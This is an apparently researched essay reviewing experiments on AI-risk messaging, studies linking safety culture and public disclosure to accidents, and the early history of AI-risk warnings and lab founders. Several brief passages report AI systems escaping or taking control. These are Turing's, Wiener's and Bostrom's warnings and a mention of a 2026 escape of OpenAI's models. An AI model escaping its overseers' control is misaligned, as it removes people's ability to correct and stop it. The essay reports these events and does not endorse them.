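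Studies of risk framing also need enough participants, because the effects are usually small. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two experiments on whether personalised what-if scenarios make distant policy risks feel closer. The researchers aimed for 300 people in each group, which would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average). They also preregistered the experiments by recording their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to test many comparisons and report only those that showed an effect.

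### Turning a shift into a number of people

Researchers usually report the change in an average, which is hard to picture. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in seven countries, measures agreement that AI requires regulation on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). As an invented example, suppose the average is 4.76 in a control group of 100 people and 0.3 higher in a group that read a warning.

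If the average answer among 100 people rises by 0.3, their answers rise by a total of 30 steps. If nobody moves down or moves up more than one step, 30 people have changed their answer. The 15 people already at 7 can't go any higher, so the 30 must come from the other 85. If the warning is equally persuasive at every point below 7, about 35% of the people at each of those points move up one step.

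| Answer | Control group | Group that read the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongly disagree) | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 |
| 4 (neither) | 20 | 16 |
| 5 | 25 | 23 |
| 6 | 20 | 22 |
| 7 (strongly agree) | 15 | 22 |

The share who agree, answering 5 or more, rises from 60% to 67%. Of every 100 people, 30 change their answer, but only seven move from not agreeing to agreeing. The other 23 agree more strongly or disagree less strongly.

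The figure of seven depends on which 30 people moved. If all 30 had already answered 5 or 6, the share who agree would not rise, and if they included all 20 people in the middle, it would rise to 80%. An average can also hide movement in both directions. If 40 people moved up a step and 10 moved down, the average would still rise by 0.3, but 50 people would have changed their answer.

Answers in the control group have a standard deviation of about 1.6, so the shift is about 0.19 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 440 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

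### Balanced information about nanotechnology

Polls in the 2000s found that the few people who knew about nanotechnology mostly liked it, and many commentators expected the rest of the public to like it too as they learned more. Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested this expectation on 1,862 American adults in December 2006 and reported the experiment in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008). *Nature Nanotechnology* published it in 2009.

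All participants read a short neutral description. About 350 of them, chosen at random, also read a paragraph on benefits, such as stronger materials and better treatments, and one on risks, such as particles that might be harmful to breathe in. Everyone then said whether the benefits or the risks were greater, and whether the difference was slight or large. The researchers converted the answers to a four-point scale, with higher numbers meaning a more favourable view.

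They also asked 30 questions about how society should work, and used the answers to sort people by whether they preferred hierarchy or equality and whether they put the individual or the community first.

| Participants | Average without the two paragraphs | Average with them |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 |
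| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The overall average hardly changed, but hierarchical individualists became more favourable and egalitarian communitarians less so. Egalitarian communitarians were slightly more favourable without the paragraphs, by 0.08, but hierarchical individualists were more favourable with them, by 0.24. Kahan and colleagues explain this by arguing that people find it easier to believe that activities they admire are safe. Individualists tend to dismiss technological risks because taking them seriously would justify restraining markets, while communitarians are suspicious of industry.

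This finding is well known, but the evidence for it has weaknesses. If the 350 readers divided evenly among the four types, there were fewer than 90 of each. Kahan and colleagues also used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and are easier to pass. The split between individualists and communitarians met the usual 5% standard, but the one between hierarchs and egalitarians did not. Each participant answered only once, so the experiment could not show whether the division lasted.

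The experiment gives stronger evidence against the argument from polls. Among people in the control group who knew about nanotechnology, 81% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the others. But those who knew about it were also less worried about nuclear power, mad cow disease and private gun ownership, and reading about nanotechnology can't have caused that. More probably, individualistic people worry less about such risks and take more interest in new technology.

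Kahan and colleagues expected even sharper divisions outside the laboratory, where people choose sources that suit them. No dispute like the one over nuclear power followed, perhaps because most people never took much notice. The result is still a concern for early discussion, because even a fair summary, given before people had made up their minds, moved some of them further apart. Kahan and colleagues thought more careful framing could prevent this, but they did not test that in this study.

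### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

The June 2023 *Nature* editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" argued that speculation about extinction draws attention away from harms already happening, such as biased decisions and misinformation. It also argued that this speculation helps technology companies, because an image of AI as all-powerful attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation.

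According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The same article also says that fear of extinction in rich countries draws capital into the digital economy at the expense of poorer countries. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the wonderful stories in popular books on superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean it is the greatest risk.

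In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) objects to the editorial, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he takes this as a crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that might end the species. He argues that anyone who dismisses the danger therefore has to show that it is extremely improbable, which *Nature* had not done. He answers the objection that this reasoning would let any wild claim stop any project by saying that the probabilities AI experts give are far from tiny. He also asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, since the same regulators will have to deal with both.

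Price's argument is about what people ought to worry about. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe actually reduce concern about present harm. It reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The first used 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

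Three groups of participants saw five headlines with opening sentences, which were about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, depending on the group. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed between groups in subject but not in tone. All participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

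Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. By the arithmetic above, this is equivalent to about one person in four moving up a step and nobody moving down. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall, and it was higher to begin with. Every group in the third experiment rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

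The second experiment gave some support to the critics. People who had read about extinction rated present harms 0.42 less serious on a ten-point scale, but also 0.36 more likely. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so three or four could be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no headline had any effect. After they corrected for this, the fall in seriousness narrowly missed the threshold, and the rise in likelihood was far from it. In the larger third experiment, people who had read about extinction rated present harms 0.11 more serious, a difference that could easily be chance.

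Hoes and Gilardi found that reading a few headlines about extinction does not reliably make people less concerned about bias or job losses. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. But the critics' claim is partly about competition for limited news coverage, legislative time and research funding. A survey respondent can rate both kinds of risk as serious, but a foundation cannot spend the same money on research into extinction and research into bias. Testing whether institutions also give attention to both would require counting articles, hearings and grants over several years.

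### Catastrophe, ordinary harm or a race with China

Campaigners want action more than concern, and several groups have tested which warnings prompt people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children moved them most, and warnings about extinction least. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot see themselves in a story about the end of humanity. Most of the researchers work for campaigning or policy organisations.

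Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the results. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers scaled the scores relative to the strongest message. If so, extinction moved people much less than environmental harm did, but the scores don't show how many people either message moved. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention, although signing takes little effort.

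The post also compares about 300 people at the largest protest by PauseAI, which campaigns against extinction risk, with more than 1,800 signatures on one Pennsylvania town's petition against a data centre. Attending a march takes far more effort than signing a petition, so the comparison is weak evidence of which cause people care about more. Social Change Lab's own funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, had listed the risk that messages that work in a controlled setting would fail outside it.

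Positive messages also change opinions. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) studied 2,142 Americans and showed some of them messages about how AI could help the environment. Those people became more optimistic, less willing to support regulation and more willing to subsidise AI. A company that advertises its product's benefits is therefore also framing its risks, and the effect of a warning depends partly on how much advertising surrounds it.

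Telling people that a danger is close does not seem to change their opinions much. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of 2,440 American adults that AI able to replace their jobs would arrive in 2026, told others 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, participants told it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those given distant dates. ScienceBlog reports that participants came to expect automation slightly sooner, but their support for policies such as retraining barely changed. These results are evidence against the view that the public ignores early warnings only because the harm seems remote.

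Another difficulty is that support for controls is already high in the United States. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, just under two-thirds of American adults backed an immediate pause in the development of advanced AI until someone proves it safe, leaving just over a third for a warning to persuade. Small changes in wording also matter. *The AI Safety Majority*, from the AI Policy Institute, reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters in which support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the question, a larger difference than most experimental effects. The institute is also an advocacy group, but the range is a good reason not to rely on any single figure, including its own.

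There is much less experimental evidence on the third framing, in which AI is a race that the United States must win against China. The framing matters politically. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law article, quotes Senator Ted Cruz's advice to beat China by innovating and to "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a 2019 GovAI report, randomly gave Americans different arguments about an arms race and concluded that communicating its dangers requires explaining the policy trade-offs. There seems to be no similar experiment from 2025 or 2026. In April 2026, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that most American voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. But everyone in the poll faced the same choice, so it cannot show whether the race argument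 changes opinions.

Framing AI risk in terms of present harms and future catastrophe may also work better when the two are combined. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 whose members reacted to messages as they heard them. The most persuasive story began with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, went on to the escape of OpenAI's models and the attack on Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophe. It appealed to liberal and conservative men and women. Focus groups are small and have no control group, but the result is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people can worry about both present and future risks.

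### Engineers and officials

Developers are the people who have to keep safety norms, but nearly all of these experiments used members of the public. The main exception is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", on a five-point scale, then read one of four randomly assigned texts and rated the statements again. The texts were an essay by computer scientist Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay from 2000, a vivid near-future scenario by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and, for comparison, a news article that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI.

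The experts' concern rose slightly, but no more than chance could explain, and the emotional scenario had much the same effect as the news article. One participant complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Field takes the lack of a clear change as a sign that experts hold settled worldviews, with some seeing AI as a controllable tool and others as an uncontrollable agent.

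His study was too small to settle it. Only 87 people finished, about 22 per text. A comparison between two groups of 22 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, roughly a full point on his scale. Asking everyone twice makes the test somewhat more sensitive, but it would probably still have missed an effect the size of Hoes and Gilardi's, about a quarter of a point. Also, 77% of the experts already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the texts could not raise that figure much.

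Field also found that experts who knew the vocabulary of AI safety worried more, and suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, just as individualists had more reason to read about nanotechnology in Kahan and colleagues' study, so teaching sceptics the vocabulary might not change their opinions.

Another experiment shows that researchers can recruit developers for this kind of work. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and members of the public to imagine working at a company whose most advanced model had feelings. It varied the information it gave them about safeguards, then asked how much they would support the project. But the employer was imaginary, and supporting a project in a survey is very different from delaying one at work.

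Experiments on officials are even harder to find. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports two waves of an ordinary survey and notes that there are relatively few studies of political elites. Two accounts, neither with a comparison group, suggest that officials respond differently from voters. The forum post that reports the weak effect of extinction messages on the public also says that ControlAI, a campaign group, used that message to win the backing of more than a hundred parliamentarians for AI safety measures. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the policy researcher Samm Sacks describes an "open secret" of Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If both accounts are right, testing messages on the public could lead campaigners to drop the ones that work best on lawmakers.

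Differences between developers and the public also limit what the experiments can show about whether early discussion builds safety norms. Developers know more, have money and careers at stake, and talk to colleagues every day. Any of these could make them harder to persuade, or make one persuaded engineer much more influential than one persuaded voter. Kahan, Hoes and Field measured opinions straight after a single short text and did not follow up. Norms form over years, as people hear a message repeatedly, hear replies to it and see what happens to colleagues who ignore it. None of the experiments measured organisational behaviour, such as safety budgets, postponed releases or hazards reported to managers.

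A company could run a more relevant experiment by randomly assigning new staff to different safety training and counting the hazards they reported over the next year. Because colleagues talk to one another, it would have to assign whole teams. With 20 teams in each of two groups, it would have a good chance of detecting an effect only if the training shifted a typical team's reporting by almost 0.9 standard deviations, about four times the effect that *The As-If Machine* looked for.

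## Statistical studies of company culture, safety records and public disclosure

Unlike the framing experiments, studies of organisations can draw on records of real conduct over several years, such as injury logs, reactor shutdowns and the dates of software fixes. But companies are not randomly assigned a culture, so any correlation in these records may have several explanations.

Early discussion can prevent accidents by building habits only if it shapes young organisations, their early culture lasts, and a culture that gives safety more weight leads to fewer accidents. Researchers have tested whether culture lasts and whether it affects accidents, but in separate studies. They have also tested whether publicity makes companies act quickly, whatever their culture.

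### Does a company's early culture last?

Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Set in Stone*, followed 6,917 companies listed on American stock exchanges between 2002 and 2021. They used machine learning to help compile a dictionary of words associated with innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork. They then scored each company every year on its use of those words in transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives answer questions from investors, and added the five scores together. Safety is not one of the five values, so the results apply to safety culture only if attention to safety lasts as long as other values do.

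Each year the researchers sorted the companies into four groups by score and followed each group for ten years. The top group started at 23.0 on average and the bottom group at 8.8. Ten years later they averaged 20.1 and 12.0, so 57% of the original gap remained. The gap narrowed mostly in the first few years, as one would expect if a few unusual calls had produced some of the extreme scores.

Li and colleagues also estimated that lasting differences between companies accounted for 86% of the variation their statistical model could explain, chief executives for 13% and the calendar year for 1%. The effects of companies and chief executives are hard to separate because most chief executives in the data led only one company. The researchers therefore looked at 122 companies that had employed one of 117 executives who moved between firms. In this group, the companies' share was 95% and the executives'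 was 1%.

Lasting differences between companies could come from their location, customers or style of talking to investors rather than from their founding. To test for early influence, Li and colleagues used each company's score in the year it first sold shares to the public. A company one standard deviation above average in that year was still 0.45 standard deviations above average later, after they allowed for its size, age, industry and finances. The influence hardly faded. Their simplest model implies that it would last more than 22,300 years, but twenty years of data can reveal little about the distant future.

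Also, half of the companies with known dates were more than nine years old when they listed on a stock exchange. The result held when Li and colleagues kept only companies that had listed within ten years of their founding. It also held when they left out the years in which a founder was still chief executive or a director, though the early influence then faded somewhat.

Li and colleagues also used surnames and old census records to infer the ancestry of 1,324 founders. Companies had higher scores if their founder's ancestors came from a country where people dislike uncertainty, or if the founder grew up in a racially diverse county. Scores were lower if the founder turned 24, a typical age for starting work, during a recession. Li and colleagues argue that these effects are probably causal, because companies do not select their founders. But investors choose which founders to back, and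 the sample contains only founders whose companies grew large enough to join a major share index. Most of these companies listed before 2002, so their "initial" culture is the first score available, often from decades after the founding.

The recession result is the closest these data come to testing whether early discussion shapes companies. If the economy at the start of a founder's career can influence the culture of a company they start later, theories of imprinting suggest that a debate about hazards might influence a young scientist in a similar way, but nobody recorded whether these founders had heard such a debate.

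The study also gives some evidence against the view that shocks change culture. After a chief executive left, scores sometimes shifted for a year or two and then returned to their old level, even when the board had removed the executive for poor performance. Large acquisitions and accounting frauds made no statistically significant difference. Scores fell noticeably after bankruptcies, but this could have been chance. Few companies go through such events, so the tests could have missed real changes. Accounting frauds are also very different from industrial accidents such as explosions. American nuclear operators did change after Three Mile Island, but they were under continuing pressure from INPO, their industry's safety institute.

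Culture can outlast the people who created it partly because those who do not fit in tend to leave. New chief executives were more likely to leave within three years if their cultural background differed sharply from their predecessor's. Among 1.8 million immigrant employees, those whose home country's values resembled their employer's were less likely to leave. A company that neglected safety from the beginning might lose careful staff in the same way, so bad habits can persist as well as good ones.

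Executives may also take habits with them to a new company. Li and colleagues studied 320 companies that appointed chief executives who had been executives elsewhere. Companies did better on an outside rating of product safety and quality when the new chief executive's former employer had a high culture score. This is the study's only result directly about safety.

### Do organisations with a better safety culture have fewer accidents?

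The expert committee that had warned about the reactor near Detroit in 1956 later commissioned a review of this question. Sorensen (2002), in *Safety Culture: A Survey of the State-of-the-Art*, first set out what a proof would require. Researchers would have to choose features of safety culture, such as managers' attention to safety, measure them in real organisations, and compare the results with a separate measure of safety. They would then need to find a simple indicator that tracked those features and estimate how much a change in it altered the chance of a reactor accident. Sorensen found no study that did all of this.

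Most of the evidence came from chemical plants, where accidents are common enough to count. Ian Donald and David Canter surveyed workers at ten plants owned by one company and measured ten aspects of their attitudes to safety, nine of which correlated with accident rates. At Sellafield, a British plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel, Terence Lee found that 16 of 19 attitudes correlated with accident rates. But in both studies the workers reported their own accidents. People who have been hurt at work may come to think less of their employer's attitude to safety, which would produce the same correlation even if attitudes had no effect on accidents.

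Serious accidents at nuclear plants are too rare to compare plants by, so researchers used substitute measures such as unplanned shutdowns. The results were hard to interpret because plants with more layers of management had more hardware failures but followed regulations better. Another team studied two plants, both chosen for their excellent safety records, so it had no poor performer for comparison. Sorensen quotes Lee's remark that there is an extensive literature on good safety culture "if we make the indirect assumption" that plants with few accidents must have one, which is what the research was supposed to prove.

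Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, had much better data. They worked for the US nuclear regulator and INPO, which had agreed to share information. In the summer of 2010, 2,876 people at 63 American nuclear sites (97% of all sites) completed a survey that asked, for example, whether safety took priority over production goals. The researchers averaged the answers for each site and compared the averages with the site's safety record in 2010 and 2011.

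A correlation of 0 means that two measures are unrelated, and −1 means that one always falls in proportion as the other rises. With a correlation of −0.3, about 60 of every 100 sites in the better half on the survey would also be in the better half on the safety measure, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

| Safety measure | Correlation with survey score, 2010 | Correlation with survey score, 2011 |
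|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety complaints to the regulator | −0.21* | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings that suggest wider weaknesses | −0.39 | −0.20* |
| Rate of human error | −0.36 | −0.22* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11* | −0.31 |
| Staff injuries | 0.01* | −0.25* |

*Not statistically significant.

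Morrow and colleagues tested 11 measures in each of the two years, and 13 of the 22 correlations were statistically significant. If culture and performance were unrelated, chance alone would produce about one significant result, although the measures overlap, so the 22 tests are not independent. Staff injuries, the outcome that most research on safety culture uses, were the exception. Injuries such as a sprained back may have little to do with how well a site runs its reactor.

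The direction of cause is still uncertain. The 2010 records include several months before the survey, so a run of shutdowns in the spring could have lowered staff's opinion of their site by the summer. The 2011 records come after the survey, but a badly run site may perform poorly in both years. Suppose the numbers of shutdowns in 2010 and 2011 correlated at 0.5. Among sites with the same 2010 record, the correlation between the survey and shutdowns in 2011 would then be about −0.11 instead of −0.27, too small to rule out chance. That adjustment would overcorrect if poor culture had also caused the 2010 shutdowns. Morrow and colleagues acknowledge that a single survey cannot establish cause and recommend repeating it for several years.

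The wording of the questions also mattered. Staff rated statements about their own responsibility for safety 6.5 out of 7 on average, and these ratings predicted very little. Answers about whether colleagues reported problems promptly and questioned how things were done predicted more. Sites that scored badly on these questions received more complaints in both years, perhaps because their staff had lost faith in the internal procedures. According to *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture*, managers almost always rate safety culture more highly than the people they manage do, so a survey that reached too many managers would make a site look better than it is.

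Correlations in other industries are similar. Morrow and colleagues summarise three meta-analyses, which combine results from earlier studies. Safety climate had a correlation of −0.22 to −0.39 with accidents and injuries, so it accounts for roughly 5% to 15% of the variation between organisations. Its correlation with safe behaviour was stronger, at 0.43 to 0.61. But employees rated both the climate and their own behaviour, and anyone who wanted to give a good impression would have rated both highly.

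The strongest accident figure, −0.39, is an average of only six studies, and the researchers had increased its size to allow for imprecise questionnaires. The evidence on timing is also limited. Clarke found that climate predicts later accidents better than it reflects earlier ones, based on six studies of later accidents and 25 of earlier ones. Beus and colleagues found the opposite.

Studies that followed the same workplaces over time had mixed results. In a five-year study, Andrew Neal and Mark Griffin found that a better safety climate made work groups more motivated, that motivated groups behaved more safely, and that safer behaviour was followed by fewer accidents the next year. Climate did not predict the next year's accidents directly. Kathryn Mearns and colleagues compared 13 offshore oil and gas installations and found correlations in the expected direction, but with so few installations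 these could have been due to chance.

An experiment reported by the psychologist Dov Zohar in 2002 is better evidence of cause. Supervisors at an equipment repair centre received weekly feedback on how often they talked to their workers about safety. Over the following months, minor injuries fell, more workers wore earplugs and safety climate scores rose. A change in managers' behaviour can therefore make work safer, at least for minor injuries and for a few months. Disasters are too rare in any group of plants for a similar experiment.

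### Does publicity change what companies do?

Publicity might improve safety without changing a company's culture, by giving the company more to lose from carelessness. Software is a good place to test this because researchers can record when someone reported a flaw, when the public learned of it and when the maker released a patch to fix it.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues collected the dates on which software flaws were published and fixed from the Computer Emergency Response Team and the security website SecurityFocus. They estimated that, once a flaw was public, the software's maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix on any given day. For example, if a maker had a 2% chance each day of fixing a secret flaw, half of such flaws would be fixed within about 34 days. If publication raised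 the daily chance to 4.7%, half would be fixed within about 14 days. In an earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), Arora and colleagues estimated that immediate publication brought a fix forward by almost 29 days.

*Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a Shape of Code blog post that reanalysed the data, found that publicly known flaws in the raw data went unfixed for longer than secret ones. This is probably because people tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and makers fixed those first. The estimated benefit of publicity therefore depends on how well the researchers adjusted for the severity of each flaw.

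The stock market gives software makers one reason to respond when flaws become public. Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal (2007) studied 147 announcements of software flaws and found that the maker's share price fell by about 0.6% on average. However, a fix protects only customers who install it, as the worms of 2001 to 2003 showed.

Laws that require companies to tell customers about stolen data should have a similar effect. California's law came into force in 2003 and most other states followed at different times, so researchers can compare states that already had such a law with those that did not. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) did this in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Companies may have become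 more careful, but customers who were warned may also have protected themselves by cancelling their cards.

Raviv Murciano-Goroff (2019) studied the effect of data breach disclosure laws by tracking which versions of web server software American firms were running. The laws led firms to use only slightly newer versions, so this type of publicity seems to have had little effect on routine maintenance.

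Companies can also respond to bad publicity by spending more on their image. Sung Choi and Eric Johnson (2019) found that American hospitals spent about 64% more on advertising in the year after a data breach than comparable hospitals did. With Christoph Lehmann, they also found that in the three years after a breach, patients with suspected heart attacks waited up to 2.7 minutes longer for a heart tracing. New security measures meant to protect data, such as stricter logins, may have caused the delay by slowing staff down.

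A newer rule could provide better evidence on security spending. Since December 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to report a serious cyberattack within four working days of deciding that it matters to investors. Researchers could compare listed companies' later security spending with that of similar private companies, although private companies seldom publish such figures.

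Studies of workplaces provide evidence more closely related to accidents. In 2009 the American workplace safety regulator began issuing press releases about employers it had fined heavily, usually when the penalty exceeded a certain amount. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) compared the effects of penalties just above and just below that amount. After a press release, other workplaces nearby in the same industry broke fewer rules and had fewer injuries. He calculated that the regulator would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

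Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017) did a similar study of a 2010 law that required listed companies to include their mines' safety records in financial reports. The records were already public, but the law made investors more likely to see them. Compared with mines whose owners did not have to comply, safety citations at these mines fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, while output per worker fell by about 0.9%.

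These studies are the best statistical evidence that publicity can improve safety, but none of them concerns early discussion. They cover actual flaws, fines and injuries involving technologies already in use, and in most cases the publicity named a company. An early warning about a whole field usually names no one, so no company's share price falls and no manager has to respond to bad publicity about their company. These results suggest that early discussion would influence companies more if it led to rules requiring each company to publish its safety record.

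### The study nobody has done

No researcher has followed a group of organisations from an early public debate to their later accidents. The link between debate and culture has been studied least. Reviewers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, writing for the nuclear regulator, called for more attention to how organisations create and maintain a safety culture.

A rough calculation suggests that a study using accident records alone could easily miss a real effect of early discussion. Suppose that early discussion improves a young company's safety culture by 0.3 standard deviations, which is a guess. If safety culture lasts as well as the values that Li and colleagues measured, about 0.14 standard deviations of that improvement would remain later. Multiplying this by the correlation of 0.24 that Beus and colleagues found between safety climate and injuries gives a difference in injuries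 of about 0.03 standard deviations. A study would need about 15,000 companies in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, and few new technologies have that many. The calculation assumes that the correlations are entirely causal and leaves out other ways early discussion could affect accidents, such as through new laws.

A better study would measure every step. It would need a list of all the laboratories and companies in a young field, including those that later closed, so that it didn't miss any ruined by an accident. It would also need founders whose exposure to the debate was not their own choice. For example, if several universities introduced a compulsory course on a technology's hazards in different years, researchers could compare companies founded by people who graduated just before and just after the change. These founders should otherwise be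 similar.

Staff would answer the same anonymous questions every year from the company's founding, and researchers would analyse managers' and workers' answers separately. Inspectors, not the companies, would record safety spending, near misses and accidents. If a serious accident happened, researchers could see whether companies whose founders had taken the course improved faster than the others. This would test the idea that early discussion prepares a field to learn from its first disaster.

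The American nuclear industry has most of these records, but its companies were decades old by the time of the 2010 survey. A new field would have to start collecting data before anyone knew whether the hazard was real. Companies would probably not volunteer, since voluntary reporting on nanomaterials failed, so a regulator or a major funder would have to require them to take part.

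## Case in progress: artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) comes closer than any other field to providing the study that nobody has done. People argued about its dangers long before anyone could build a capable system, some of them later founded today's leading companies, and those companies had their first serious incidents in 2026. But the founders chose to join the argument, so they probably worried more than most engineers from the beginning. The events are also recent, and companies were still changing their policies from month to month in early December 2026.

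### Warnings before there was anything to control

In a 1951 lecture, the British mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, who should expect them to take control at some stage. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the American mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine might pursue a goal that was not quite the one its owners wanted, and act too fast for them to interfere. In 1965 I. J. Good, Turing's wartime codebreaking colleague, wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design an even cleverer one, which could then do the same. AI researchers now call this recursive self-improvement.

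No laboratory could build such a machine, so nobody had to act on these warnings. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a wide readership with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which examined how a system much cleverer than people might escape their control. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then a new charity, invited AI researchers and people worried about AI to a private meeting in Puerto Rico. Signatories to an open letter published that month called for research on making AI reliable and beneficial. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, gave the institute $10 million, and within months it had shared about $7 million among 37 research projects.

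The letter treated the danger as an unsolved technical problem, blamed nobody and recommended more research. Thousands of people signed it, including many who built AI for a living, and signing it did not require them to give anything up. The biologists' letter of 1974, by contrast, had asked its readers to put off experiments they wanted to do.

In January 2017 the institute held another meeting at Asilomar, deliberately imitating the biologists. The participants drew up a list of 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90% of them supported. One principle is that teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", and another is that systems that could rapidly improve themselves should be strictly controlled. Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI were among those who endorsed the list.

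The 1975 statement specified gloves, air locks and forbidden experiments, and a major funder adopted it the next day. The AI principles named no experiments and no funder adopted them, so nobody could have told whether a laboratory was breaking them. They show that leading developers knew the arguments by 2017, but not that those developers had agreed to do anything specific.

### Founders who had heard the warnings

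Early discussion had a more direct effect on who started companies. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in London with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines. In a 2011 interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". The founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 on the condition that Google set up an ethics board, but Google never published the names of the board's members.

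In February 2015 Sam Altman, then a technology investor, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Three months later he emailed Elon Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". That December, they and several others founded OpenAI as a non-profit. The email became public years later, during a lawsuit between the two men.

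Dario Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues to found Anthropic in 2021. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that he had been working on the risks of AI since 2016. He founded the company to start what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic would show that careful practices were compatible with commercial success and rivals would copy them. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice.

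In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, so rivals may get a false impression of what engineers care about. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders thought they could do better than OpenAI. Concern about AI risk therefore led people to start competing laboratories as well as safety teams. Musk is the clearest example. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, which none of the leading laboratories did. He launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

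The field of AI safety also grew. Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked in it full time in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. His figures depend on which organisations he included, and they are far smaller than the number of people making AI more capable.

### Impact statements at a research conference

Nearly all machine-learning researchers care about getting papers into conferences. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, required authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, including ethical aspects and effects on society. Authors could write that the requirement did not apply to them, and reviewers could not reject a paper because of its statement alone. Ethics reviewers examined a few papers separately, and the organisers reported rejecting four on ethical grounds.

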